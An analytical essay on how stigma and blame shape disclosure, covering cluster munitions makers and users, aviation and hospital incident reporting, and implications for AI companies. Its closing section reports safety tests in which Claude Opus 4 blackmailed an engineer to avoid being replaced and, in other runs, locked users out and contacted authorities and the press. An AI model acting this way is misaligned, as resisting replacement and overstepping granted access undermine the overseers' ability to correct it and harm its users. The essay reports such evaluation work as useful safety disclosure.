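Many of the countries that gave up landmines could manage without them. A company that earns money from a weapon, or an army that still wants it, is harder to influence through stigma. Cluster munitions test both cases, because private companies made many of them and several armies have kept using them since other governments agreed to a ban.

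A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many fail to explode and can kill people years later, as mines do. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which governments adopted in 2008, bans using, making, stockpiling and transferring them. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports that 112 countries are full members, 12 more have signed, and researchers have confirmed no use by a member since 2008. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel never joined.

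### Why Textron stopped

Some investors turned against the manufacturers before the convention existed. In May 2007, the ethics council of Norway's state pension fund recommended excluding Rheinmetall of Germany and Hanwha of South Korea. From 2009, the Dutch peace organization PAX published a list of manufacturers and the banks and funds investing in them. By 2017, 88 financial institutions had policies against such investments and ten countries had banned them, according to Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production*.

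The American company Textron was on PAX's list from the start. It made the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, a bomb that releases 40 submunitions with sensors for finding vehicles. It had supplied more than 7,900 of these bombs to the US Air Force and to foreign buyers such as India and Saudi Arabia.

On 30 August 2016, Textron announced that it would stop making cluster munitions. In a filing to the American financial regulator, quoted by Inside Defense, the company blamed reduced orders. Foreign sales needed approval from the administration and Congress, which the company wrote was difficult to get in the "current political environment". Textron expressed no regret about the weapon, and a spokesman quoted in ARY News' *Last US cluster-bomb maker to stop production* still called it "smart" and "reliable".

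Textron depended on foreign buyers because the US government had last budgeted for new cluster munitions in 2007. In May 2016, after researchers found Textron's bombs in Yemen, the Obama administration suspended transfers to Saudi Arabia. That June, the House of Representatives narrowly rejected a proposal to write a suspension into law, by 216 votes to 204. So stigma probably hurt Textron mainly by making export approvals harder to get.

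Campaigners believe investors mattered too. Stop Explosive Investments' *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions* (2016) cites a financial analyst who said that many European investors had excluded Textron. But the campaign counted 49 institutions that still had about $12.4 billion invested in the company, and Textron had kept making cluster munitions through seven years on PAX's list. In 2011 it won an Indian order worth $257 million. The timing suggests lost sales mattered more.

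The evidence for investor influence is better in Singapore. *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025*, the annual report of the campaign group ICBL-CMC, quotes a letter from the president of Singapore Technologies Engineering, the country's only manufacturer of cluster munitions. He wrote that the company stopped making them in 2015, partly because investors often asked about its position. Researchers have not reported new production in Singapore since.

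Textron delivered its last cluster bombs in the second quarter of 2017, but PAX found that it had contracts running into 2018 to maintain the bombs for the US government and to support the Indian air force's flight tests.

### Where the production went

Hanwha kept making cluster munitions for years after the Norwegian recommendation. In 2020 it moved the business into a new company, Korea Defense Industry. Hwang reports in *Hanwha Co., Ltd. Spins Off Dispersed Munitions Business in Defense Sector* that Hanwha expected the move to remove uncertainty about global standards and improve its brand value. Park reports in *Hanwha Co., Ltd. Sells Stake in Cluster Munitions Business* that Hanwha then sold 78 per cent of the shares to a firm set up mainly by employees moving to the new company. The rest of the shares went to those employees. Hanwha reportedly decided to sell because the business was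 hurting its other sales abroad.

The sale solved Hanwha's problem, but South Korea kept making cluster munitions. In June 2025, its defence ministry confirmed that a contractor had produced them in 2024 but refused to say which types.

In Israel, production moved from a private company to the state. Elbit Systems, a private arms company, bought Israel's last known cluster munition manufacturer in November 2018. The British bank HSBC sold its Elbit shares within weeks, citing its policy on cluster munitions, although a group campaigning for a boycott of Israel claimed credit. Elbit said it would not continue the cluster munition work, and in 2020 it confirmed it had stopped making the M999, a new artillery shell.

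The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026) reports that the Israeli government founded a state-owned arms company, Tomer, in 2018, with no limits on making cluster weapons. The US Army adopted the M999 under a new name, the XM1208, and in September 2025 it ordered $210 million worth from Tomer without competitive bidding, more than Tomer's total sales in the previous year. A US Army document from 2024 also lists Elbit as a production partner, despite the company's pledge.

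Tomer has no private shareholders who could be embarrassed, and its owner wants the weapon. In the payoff model, stigma (S) was high for Elbit and low for Tomer, so production moved to the company that would suffer less. The pressure may still have caused a delay, since five years passed between Elbit's confirmation and the American order, but the army would have spent some of that time on testing anyway.

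A list of companies that have quit can therefore grow while the weapon stays in production. The same could happen with AI. If the company sold its model for swindling pensioners to a little-known private firm, the company's investors and engineers would be satisfied, but pensioners would be no safer.

### When a definition decides what counts

The Pentagon did not publicize the Tomer contract, although it appears in a public database. The entry, which HigherGov reproduces, lists the weapon as a "155MM HE Advanced Submunition XM1208 Projectile", with a spending limit of $829.1 million. An arms researcher would recognize the word "submunition", but a journalist searching for cluster weapons might miss the entry.

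The convention permits some weapons that scatter submunitions. A munition is exempt if it has fewer than ten submunitions, each weighs more than four kilograms, and each is designed to detect and attack a single target. Each must also have an electronic self-destruct mechanism and be able to deactivate itself if that mechanism fails. The negotiators wanted to ban weapons that hit wide areas and leave unexploded remnants, and they thought a munition meeting all these conditions would do neither.

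Two European shells qualify for the exemption, the German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS. Each releases two submunitions that search for armoured vehicles. An army that wants to destroy tanks can buy one of these instead of an older shell that scatters dozens of bomblets, and civilians are probably safer as a result. But both designs are older than the convention, so the exemption kept them legal but did not prompt their development.

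An American rocket is better evidence that the pressure changed designs. In June 2008, three weeks after negotiators adopted the convention, the US defence secretary ordered the armed forces to stop using cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 per cent by the end of 2018. In 2015, manufacturers began producing a rocket warhead to replace one of the older cluster munitions. It contains no submunitions, so it can't leave unexploded ones behind, but its 160,000 tungsten fragments can still kill people nearby. The Pentagon relaxed the deadline in 2017 because it did not have enough replacements.

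The XM1208 would not qualify for the convention's exemption, even though it releases nine submunitions and the limit is fewer than ten. The exemption also requires each submunition to weigh more than four kilograms and to seek its own target. Nine submunitions that heavy would weigh over 36 kilograms, and a whole shell of this size weighs only about 45. The XM1208's submunitions also burst in the air and scatter tungsten over an area instead of seeking individual targets. Elbit listed the M999 among the munitions that the convention prohibits. The United States never joined the convention, so it can buy the shell.

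The XM1208 may still be less dangerous to civilians than the shells it replaces. An older American shell, the M864, releases 72 submunitions. If 10 per cent fail, each shell leaves about seven unexploded. If the XM1208 meets its target of 1 per cent, it would leave about one for every 11 shells. However, such weapons tend to fail more often in combat than in tests. The manufacturer of Israel's M85 submunition claimed that fewer than 0.1 per cent would be left in a hazardous state, but researchers who examined strikes in Lebanon in 2006 found that about 10 per cent had not exploded. At that rate, each XM1208 would still leave only about one unexploded submunition, but the danger to civilians might not fall if the shell's better reputation led armies to fire many more of them or to fire them closer to towns.

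Myanmar's government has used the definition more crudely. After a UN investigator accused its forces of dropping cluster munitions, it replied in March 2024 that its weapons did not have the characteristics the convention describes. Researchers who examined the evidence disagree. Myanmar never joined the convention and had no legal need to meet its definition, so the reply suggests that the government expected the label "cluster munitions" to hurt it, though rejecting the label did not protect the people being bombed. Diplomats debating which weapons count as autonomous face a similar risk, since a government can deny having autonomous weapons if its systems fall outside the agreed definition.

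### Yemen: from denial to a partial admission

A coalition led by Saudi Arabia began bombing Yemen in March 2015. That month, its spokesman said it was not using cluster bombs. In early May, Human Rights Watch published evidence of Textron's cluster bombs in northern Yemen. The spokesman then acknowledged that the coalition had used them, but described them as weapons against vehicles, not people.

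Human Rights Watch (2016) added to the physical evidence with a photograph of part of a Textron bomb, with two submunitions still attached, from an attack on a cement factory's quarry that February. The find embarrassed the American government as well as the Saudi one, because American law allowed exports of cluster munitions only if they failed less than 1 per cent of the time and the buyer kept them away from civilian areas.

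In May 2016, Amnesty International reported finding a British-made BL-755, an older bomb that carries 147 submunitions. Britain had sold these bombs to Saudi Arabia in the 1980s, long before it joined the convention and destroyed its own stock. The British government said it would investigate.

On 19 December 2016, the coalition admitted it had made limited use of the BL-755. It said it had aimed only at military targets, pointed out that its members had not joined the convention, and promised to stop using that type. Britain's defence secretary confirmed the use to Parliament the same day.

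The coalition gave up each position only after outsiders found evidence against it. The markings on the bombs identified the manufacturers, which drew in the American and British governments. The coalition could ignore human rights groups more easily than these two governments, because it needed them for aircraft and spare parts. Its promise covered only the type that had embarrassed Britain. Human rights groups reported attacks with Brazilian-made cluster rockets that same month and again in February 2017.

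The use of cluster munitions in Yemen appears to have eventually stopped. ICBL-CMC found no reports of new use there in its 2025 edition. Stigma may have contributed, but a truce in 2022 also ended most of the coalition's bombing.

### Open use, open transfers and an open exit

Russian forces used cluster munitions on the first day of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, in February 2022, but President Putin said in July 2023 that Russia had not used any. Ukraine does not deny using them and says its forces respect the laws of war.

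Ukraine was candid about cluster munitions but refused to discuss the mines at Izium. It had promised by treaty to give up mines but had made no such promise about cluster munitions, so it could admit to them without admitting that it had broken a treaty.

In July 2023, the Biden administration announced it would give Ukraine cluster shells. The White House had said the year before that Russian use of such weapons could be a war crime. It now argued that American shells failed less often than Russian ones. It also argued that Ukraine was defending its land and had promised to record where it fired the shells. The United States had announced at least seven transfers by October 2024, and some of the weapons passed through Germany, a member of the convention.

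Secrecy would have been difficult, since Ukrainian gunners would fire the shells in front of journalists and leave marked fragments behind. Other countries also reportedly supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions, but their governments denied it. Some of those denials may be true, but the pattern fits Adler-Nissen's view that very powerful states can ignore a stigma that weaker ones try to avoid.

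The American position has since hardened. In December 2025, the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the convention. Russia cast the only other vote against it. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine. One of the companies involved is from Bulgaria, a member of the convention. American law requires such notices, so officials may have disclosed the plan even if it embarrassed them.

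The table compares the two latest editions of the campaign's annual report, using figures from ICBL-CMC, Handicap International and Mines Action Canada (2026).

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed users | Myanmar, Russia, Syria, Ukraine | Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand, Ukraine |
| Countries making the weapon or keeping the option | 17 | 18 |
| Countries with evidence of new production | 4 | 9 |
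| Full members of the convention | 111 | 112 |
| Recorded casualties in the previous year | 314 | 1,063 |

Some of these changes come from better information. Researchers added Ukraine as the eighteenth producer because they re-examined evidence of a missile test in 2019. The casualty figure for 2025 includes some soldiers, while the one for 2024 included none. But civilians made up 87 per cent of the 2025 casualties whose status was known, so the increase is mostly real. The new producers include Poland and Romania, although Aeroteh, the Romanian manufacturer, had told researchers in 2023 that it was not involved in the cluster munitions business.

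Lithuania is the only country to have left the convention. It gave notice on 6 September 2024, four days before the members' annual meeting, which it did not attend, and its withdrawal took effect in March 2025. Lithuania had never made, stockpiled or used cluster munitions, and in 2015 it had been the lead co-sponsor of the first UN resolution supporting the ban.

Lithuania officially gave seven reasons for leaving the Convention on Cluster Munitions, including Russia's use of the weapon in Ukraine and a need for "a full spectrum of defensive tools". It also promised to buy munitions with self-destruct features. More than 47 countries expressed concern or regret, as did 101 Nobel laureates, but at their meeting the convention's members only asked Lithuania to reconsider and offered to talk.

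The first of Lithuania's seven reasons for leaving the convention was that no other state in the region had joined it, including Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Finland. No other country left with Lithuania, but leaving brought it into line with the neighbours it expected to fight beside, who had no reason to condemn it. As with the Mine Ban Treaty, the opinion of close allies seems to have mattered more than the number of countries that disapproved.

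### Winning governments over with praise

Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that the early momentum behind the bans on landmines and cluster munitions came from governments' ambition to lead and the praise they received, rather than from shaming laggards or from governments copying their peers. In her account, the great powers' opposition even helped. By rejecting the bans, Washington and Moscow gave medium-sized countries a chance to lead that they would hardly have had on an issue the two powers already controlled.

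Some of the restraint that people attribute to fear of disgrace may have come from a wish for credit, which complicates the case for stigma. A government that wants credit has a reason to publicize what it gives up. Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions have declared and destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions. Britain, which had used the weapon in Iraq and the former Yugoslavia, accounted for more than 190,000 of the munitions.

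But praise can also encourage governments to lie. Suppose nobody stigmatizes a weapon, but a government that renounces it earns praise worth 20. As in the payoff model, secrecy reduces the government's payoff by 5 and getting caught reduces it by another 20. A government that gets caught also loses the praise. With a 20 per cent chance of exposure, a government that values the weapon at 10 gets 10 by keeping it openly, 17 by pretending to renounce it and 20 by giving it up. A government that values the weapon at 60 gets 60 by keeping it openly, 67 by pretending and 20 by giving it up. If the chance of exposure rises to 80 per cent, pretending is worth only 43 to the second government, so it keeps the weapon openly.

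Praise therefore works best when governments don't much want the weapon and when it rewards actions outsiders can check, such as blowing up a stockpile in front of foreign inspectors. An AI company could earn credit for letting outsiders test its models and publish what they find. If people praised it just for reporting no dangerous capabilities, it would have another reason not to look for any.

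## Aviation and medicine: what happens to reports when blame is removed

Campaigns against mines and cluster munitions made it harmful to be known for involvement with these weapons. Some aviation authorities have taken the opposite approach to mistakes, promising pilots and air traffic controllers that reporting an error would not get them punished. Denmark also promised to keep the reports from the newspapers.

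A jump in reports after blame is removed can show how much people were hiding, provided they make about as many errors as before. But a new scheme usually changes several things at once, such as which events people must report and whether failing to report is an offence, so the size of the jump can be misleading.

### Denmark opens its files, then closes them

In 1997, freedom-of-information law forced Denmark's Civil Aviation Administration to reveal the contents of the incident reports it had collected. Airlines and other operators protested. By 1998 the administration was receiving half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of its directors. The country's accident investigators also stopped giving the administration additional information.

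This is fairly close to a test of the effect of publicity alone, because the authorities could already prosecute someone over a report before 1997. After that, journalists also became more likely to read the reports. Danish flying can hardly have become twice as safe in two years, so people had probably stopped reporting about half of the incidents they would once have reported.

Controllers were already silent for another reason. They feared sanctions if they reported a loss of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. In 2000 the chairman of their association explained this on prime-time television, and a parliamentary committee asked to hear more. The following year, parliament unanimously changed the law.

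Under the new law, anyone who fails to report an incident can be fined. Someone who reports within 72 hours is safe from prosecution and discipline over it, and an official who leaks the report commits an offence. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, an article in an online aviation safety library, adds that if a pilot reports a situation that a controller caused, the controller is protected only by reporting it too. This makes silence riskier for each of them, because the other may report.

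Controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the law and 980 in the first year after it, according to GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation safety specialists. The group also found that reports of losses of separation rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Most of the other reports concerned minor deviations, technical faults and similar events, which controllers had rarely reported before and now had to. Reports of the same kind of event therefore roughly tripled. If the true number of losses of separation stayed the same, controllers had been reporting at most about a third of them before the law.

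Pilots' reports rose by more than 75 per cent over the first two years, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). This rise may have done little more than reverse the fall in reports in 1997. If reports had stayed at half their 1996 level until the law changed, a 75 per cent rise would have brought them back to about 88 per cent of that level.

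The law made it an offence not to report at the same time as it protected people who did, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from removing blame. The earlier fall in reports is better evidence of the effect of blame, because it happened when publicity increased and there was no new duty to report.

### Three Dutch controllers in court

On 10 December 1998, in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, a trainee controller cleared a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 to take off while a truck was towing a Boeing 747 across the same runway. The Delta pilots saw the 747 in time and stopped. SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* reports that two investigations mainly found faults in how the tower worked. The buttons on a new panel were ambiguous, the assistant controller had no ground-radar screen, and the trainee's coach was also working as supervisor.

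A prosecutor charged all three controllers with endangering air traffic. The first court acquitted the assistant and fined the other two about $450 each. Both sides appealed, and in 2002 a higher court found all three guilty but imposed no punishment. During the case, the number of incidents that controllers reported fell by half. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024) gives the controllers' explanation: "I'm not stupid, I'm not going to write myself a ticket."

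This case is useful for thinking about stigma because the three controllers ultimately received no penalty. Their colleagues had watched them spend years as defendants and be found guilty, and that was enough to discourage reporting. Keeping quiet wouldn't have saved the three from prosecution, because the Delta captain had gone to the aviation police.

Safer work seems an unlikely explanation for the fall in reports, even though the tower's equipment improved after the incident. Reporting recovered after about five years (Brüggen and Smeitink, 2014), and real incidents would be unlikely to halve and then rise again just as relations with prosecutors improved.

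A bigger weakness is that most accounts of the case go back to the Dutch air traffic control organization, LVNL, which was furious about the prosecution and where Brüggen is safety manager. LVNL (2024) itself calls this one of the only reported cases in which an air traffic service could quantify the effect of prosecutions. In 2004 Flight International reported that Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, had not yet seen a similar drop elsewhere. Houtman (2009), in *What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code*, drew on 57 interviews and found that tougher prosecution was associated with less willingness to report in some fields. But Houtman had moved from the aviation police to LVNL, and the evidence is mostly what people said about their own willingness.

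Astrid Nienhuis, the prosecutor, still defends the case. Nienhuis thinks LVNL had been trying to keep the police and the courts out of its affairs, and that only a criminal case could change that. The argument has some merit, because outsiders cannot check whether an organization that investigates itself in private has learned from its errors.

Under the compromise that followed, prosecutors have since 2007 generally acted only on intent, gross negligence or serious danger, and they can't use a person's own report as evidence against that person. In return, LVNL now tells the prosecutor directly when something serious happens, so the prosecutor hears about more incidents than before. LVNL says nobody in Dutch commercial aviation has been prosecuted for more than ten years.

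### Why American pilots would talk to NASA

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching Washington's Dulles airport at night and narrowly missed a mountain. They told their company, which warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake in the same place, and all 92 people on board died. NASA's *ASRS* traces the American national reporting scheme to the discovery that United had known of the danger but had no way to pass the knowledge on.

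The FAA started a reporting programme in April 1975. AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview with a former director of the scheme that replaced it, says that the FAA programme received no reports in six months. An older source, Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), says that the FAA ran the programme "without result", but also refers to a "light flow" of information before NASA took over. The count of zero may therefore be a later exaggeration, but the programme failed by both accounts.

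Pilots distrusted the FAA because they had helped it with an earlier study of near-collisions and believed it had manipulated or left out what they told it. The airline pilots' union said the agency could not be the one to receive the reports. So in April 1976 NASA took over. It had the expertise to analyse reports and no power to punish anyone, and it removed the names before the FAA saw anything. The designers expected about 2,000 reports a year and got more than 5,000.

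The FAA also promised immunity. At first, one report protected everyone involved in the incident, including people who hadn't filed it. By 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, wanted to abolish the immunity. He said it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots over two years, while the agency completed 324. One airline had handed its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

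Pilots' and controllers' groups warned that reporting would suffer, and they reached a compromise with the FAA. From then on, a report protected only the person who filed it, and only if the FAA had not caught that person in a violation since the first programme began. The agency could still record a violation but would not impose a penalty. As before, the protection did not cover crimes or accidents.

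The scheme survived this quite easily. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Corrie, 1997) reports that intake rose from about 3,000 to 32,000 reports a year. By 2017 it had passed 94,000. Traffic grew over those forty years and more people heard of the scheme, so the increase can't measure how much pilots once hid. But it does suggest that a limited promise is enough to get people to report, provided they believe it.

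Fear of punishment is also only one reason people stay silent. About 42 per cent of the reports to NASA involve no broken rule, so those reporters had no penalty to escape. American controllers already had NASA's protection when the FAA, under an agreement with their union, started a separate programme in which local committees investigate and resolve each report. According to *Voluntary Revelations* (Rosenkrans, 2012), controllers sent NASA at most 1,689 reports in any year of the previous decade, but sent 8,474 through the new programme in 2010.

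Dekker and Laursen (2007), in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, followed an organization with 400 front-line operators for two years as it made a similar change. Previously, operators who made a mistake had to report to a manager, who usually responded with a reprimand or extra training. Afterwards, they could go to a confidential safety team of fellow operators. Reports increased, which the operators explained mainly by saying they could now make a difference, and secondly by their immunity.

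Operators had readily confessed under the old system too, because a quick admission of carelessness ended the matter before anyone asked harder questions. One recalled, "I didn't tell the truth about what took place," and said the manager had encouraged this. Anyone counting reports would have thought the workforce was honest. Blame can evidently remove most of the useful information from reports without reducing their number.

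### Where just culture draws the line

These schemes follow a principle known in aviation as just culture, under which honest mistakes go unpunished but recklessness and intentional wrongdoing do not. A mistake and a reckless act can look identical from outside. A controller might clear a take-off without noticing a vehicle on the runway, which is a mistake, or see the vehicle and clear the take-off anyway, betting that it will be gone in time, which is reckless.

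GAIN Working Group E describes a test by the psychologist James Reason for separating blameless errors from culpable acts. Investigators ask the person's peers whether someone equally competent and well motivated might have done the same in that situation. If so, the person is probably blameless, and punishment would leave the cause in place. The Schiphol trainee would probably be judged blameless, since almost anyone could have misread that panel, but a pilot who had been drinking would not.

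The schemes leave reporters with some uncertainty. In Denmark, investigators can give management a reporter's name if they see gross negligence, substance abuse or a loss of competence, and the employer may then retrain the person or take away a licence. The law doesn't count this as punishment, although a controller who has lost a licence might see it that way. American immunity ends when an incident becomes an accident, which is often a matter of luck. That rule is easy to defend to victims' families, but it withdraws protection when the most is at stake.

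Just culture also allows people to disapprove of mistakes. Pilots still think flying drunk is disgraceful, even with reporting schemes in place. A profession can apparently keep its taboos as long as it treats people who report problems differently from people who do something forbidden.

### The hospital units with the most errors

In 1996 the organizational researcher Amy Edmondson published a study of drug errors in eight units at two hospitals. For six months, investigators checked patients' charts for errors and asked staff about them, while a questionnaire measured each unit's teamwork and the quality of its nurse manager. Detected errors ranged from about 2 to 24 per thousand patient-days. Units with better managers and better working relationships had more detected errors, although Edmondson had expected them to make fewer.

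Edmondson suspected that these units were more willing to talk about mistakes. She asked an observer who knew neither the error counts nor the questionnaire results to judge how openly people in each unit discussed them. His ranking of the units by openness nearly matched their ranking by detected errors. In the units with the fewest detected errors, nurses said their managers made them feel guilty or treated them like children when something went wrong.

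Suppose one hospital unit makes 30 errors per thousand patient-days and records 80 per cent of them, while another makes 40 and records 5 per cent. The first unit's count is 24 and the second's is 2, so a director who rewarded low counts would promote the manager of the unit that makes more errors.

Eight units is a very small sample, though, and nobody knew how many errors each unit had actually made. The open units might have had sicker patients who needed more drugs, which would also produce more errors. The study gives good reason to distrust the counts, but it can't show that the open units were safer.

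Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) also had trouble finding that in a much larger study, *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, which analysed a decade of reports from English hospitals. Hospitals that reported more did not have significantly different death rates, but they faced fewer legal claims. Staff reported more where they believed their reports were confidential. Howell and her co-authors advised against using reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety, which English regulators had been doing.

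### Did more reports mean fewer accidents?

Some individual reports clearly led to the removal of a danger. Pilots told NASA that mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert were blinding them. NASA sent out an alert, the mirrors were eventually repositioned, and complaints fell. The FAA had approved the plant, so without the reports it might have learned of the problem from a crash.

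It is harder to show that a whole scheme made flying safer. In Denmark, early reports showed that private pilots kept entering runways without permission, and the authorities began a campaign about it in the autumn of 2002. Christensen gives the number of such incidents involving private pilots each year:

| 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 52 | 31 | 18 | 9 |

The jump in 2003 probably came from the campaign, which taught pilots what to report. The fall afterwards could mean pilots had learned to stay off the runway or had lost interest in reporting. The total number of Danish reports favours the first explanation. It averaged about 3,700 a year up to early 2007, close to the 3,617 in 2002, so pilots and controllers had not stopped reporting in general.

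Something similar happened at Schiphol. When LVNL began asking controllers to report every runway incursion, the number of reports rose, which displeased its executives. Years later the incidents became less severe, and then the total began to fall. The drop in severity is stronger evidence that safety improved, because a near-collision has witnesses in two cockpits and is hard to leave unreported. But the airport had also installed an alarm in 2010 that warns the tower of a possible collision, and had added new taxiways and better signs. Reports helped the safety team decide where changes were needed, so it is difficult to separate the effect of reporting from the effect of those changes.

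Fatal accidents are too rare to be a good measure of whether a reporting scheme improves safety. If an airline has one every 20 years and a scheme halves the risk, the change will take many decades to detect. Dekker and Laursen cite a review of 58 studies of safety measures in several industries, which concluded that effects on what organizations learned were almost impossible to demonstrate. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft have also gained collision warnings, terrain warnings and better engines, so it is hard to tell how much reporting contributed.

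More recent work raises doubts about how well organizations use the reports. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports from European airline pilots. Confidentiality helped, but chances to learn were often missing, particularly when the cause was a pilot's poor decision. In medicine, *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* cites a study of 11 Massachusetts hospitals that found preventable harm in 7 per cent of admissions, after decades of effort to improve safety.

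The evidence that blame suppresses reports is considerably stronger than the evidence that extra reports prevent accidents. The evidence on suppression matters most for whether stigma produces silence. Whether a reporting scheme is worthwhile depends more on whether the reports prevent accidents, so anyone who proposes one for AI should say who will read the reports and what they will have the power to fix.

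### Southwest's cracked aircraft

Reporting programs can cover companies as well as individual pilots and nurses who make mistakes. Under the FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, an airline that reports its own violation and corrects it can avoid a penalty.

In March 2007, Southwest Airlines discovered that it had missed mandatory inspections for fuselage cracks on dozens of its aircraft. The inspector general's office at the US Department of Transportation (DOT OIG) later found that the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for Southwest could have grounded the aircraft but instead encouraged the airline to report the problem through the disclosure programme. The FAA accepted the disclosure on 19 March. The affected aircraft, five of which had cracks, made 1,451 more flights while Southwest caught up on the inspections.

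The Washington Times (2008) reported that the airline had told the FAA the aircraft were no longer flying. Two other FAA inspectors objected, and the matter reached Congress. Nextgov's *FAA moves to improve safety oversight* (2008) and other outlets reported that the inspector general found the agency had failed to protect employees from retaliation for raising safety problems. The FAA eventually proposed a $10.2 million fine for a violation that its own office had agreed to forgive.

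Kaplow and Shavell's discount still deters violations because violators who confess must pay something, whereas the FAA's deal would have cost Southwest nothing. Suppose an airline would save 10 by skipping inspections but face an expected fine of 20, so it inspects. If confession is free, the airline can skip the inspections, confess afterwards and keep the 10. Sweeping immunity for polluters had a similar effect in Guerrero and Innes's study. The FAA programme's conditions are supposed to prevent such abuse, but they work only if the inspector is willing to refuse a disclosure.

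The inspector general, Calvin Scovel, concluded that the FAA's office had developed an "overly collaborative relationship" with Southwest. ENN's *Watchdog says FAA, Southwest ties too close* quotes him saying that relying too heavily on voluntary disclosure "promotes a pattern of excessive leniency". The FAA called the affair an isolated incident. But an FAA investigation after 2019 found that the office overseeing Southwest had again accepted events into a disclosure programme that did not qualify for it, including two accidents. The office had also let the airline fly 88 aircraft whose required inspections were incomplete.

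Southwest disclosed its violation, so the programme worked by the standard of the reporting schemes. The regulator knew within days, but passengers didn't find out for about a year because the people who received the disclosure now had their own reasons to keep it quiet.

### What carries over to AI developers

The reporting schemes apply most directly to people who work inside AI companies. Suppose a tester at the company with the swindling model discovers what it can do, or an engineer realizes that a safeguard has been switched off for a month by mistake. If the company usually reprimands people who report such things, it can expect brief and not quite true confessions, like those Dekker and Laursen's operators gave. The company would give up little by protecting the tester and the engineer, and it would learn more about its own model.

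Nobody at Schiphol wanted the 747 on the runway, and a pilot who ignores a danger may die of it, but an AI developer can profit from a capability that harms other people. A developer whose model turns out to be able to swindle pensioners may be no more to blame than someone who misreads a panel. Selling the model anyway is a choice, and just culture has never protected choices of that kind. A reporting scheme for developers would therefore have to shield them from blame for the capability they found, but not for what they did next.

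Reason's test also works badly for companies in a race. A developer that cut its safety testing from three months to three weeks could say that any competent rival under the same pressure would have done the same, and may well be right. When a controller can give that answer, it suggests that the tower is badly designed, and the employer can rebuild it. Accepting it from a developer would excuse the whole industry, and competing companies have no common employer to change the conditions.

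Anonymity is also harder to arrange in AI. NASA can remove the names of the pilot and the airline and still publish a useful account, because thousands of other flights fit the description. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models. If a report said that one of these models had unexpectedly learned to break into banks' computer systems, readers would quickly guess which company had built it, and most of them would probably be right.

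A confidential scheme could avoid this by giving the details only to a government body, as Denmark does. Secrecy is workable in Danish aviation because the authority that reads the reports can usually act on them, and the public still gets yearly statistics. Under such a scheme for AI, pensioners' families and rival developers whose models may have the same ability would hear nothing unless the government body chose to warn them. After Southwest, they would have reason to ask that someone who had no part in accepting the disclosure, such as an inspector general, also read it.

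## What AI companies disclose, and what it costs them

After a Dutch prosecutor charged three air traffic controllers, their colleagues reported half as many incidents. AI companies also publish embarrassing findings, mostly in system cards, which are documents describing a new model's tests, risks and safeguards. If people condemn a company that publishes an alarming finding but not rivals that disclose less, the company's later system cards should contain fewer such findings. Anthropic is a good company to check because a finding it published in 2025 alarmed the public twice.

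### A test in which the model blackmails an engineer

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a 120-page system card. The programmer Willison noted in *System Card* (2025) that this was nearly three times as long as the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model. The Claude Opus 4 card was also Anthropic's first to include a detailed alignment assessment, which examines whether a model acts against its developer's intentions (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2025).

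In one test, the model worked as an assistant at an invented company and could read the staff's emails. It learned from them that the company was about to replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Even when the emails implied that the new system shared its values, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84 per cent of runs. It did so more often when the new system had different values.

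The testers had left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* reported that when the model had more options, it showed a "strong preference" for ethical methods, such as emailing pleas to managers.

In other tests, the model had control of a computer, instructions to act boldly, and evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, such as faked drug trial results. It sometimes locked the users out of their systems or emailed the authorities and the press.

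Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, described this behaviour on social media on launch day. Many readers concluded that Claude would report its own customers, and Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, told people to stop using it. Bowman deleted the post, saying people were taking it out of context, and explained that the behaviour appeared only with unusual tools and instructions. BGR, a technology news site, wrote that the controversy overshadowed the model's improved abilities.

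Anthropic left the system card online with the findings in it, but its staff had learned that stating a fact plainly on social media causes far more trouble than including it in a long technical document.

This happened again in February 2026. Green's *When AI Blackmail Goes Viral* describes a clip of Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's UK policy chief, telling a security conference that the model could blackmail an engineer who was going to shut it off. Asked whether it had also been ready to kill someone, she said yes and called this "a massive concern". ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, posted the clip, which got 3.7 million views. Anthropic had published the blackmail result nine months earlier.

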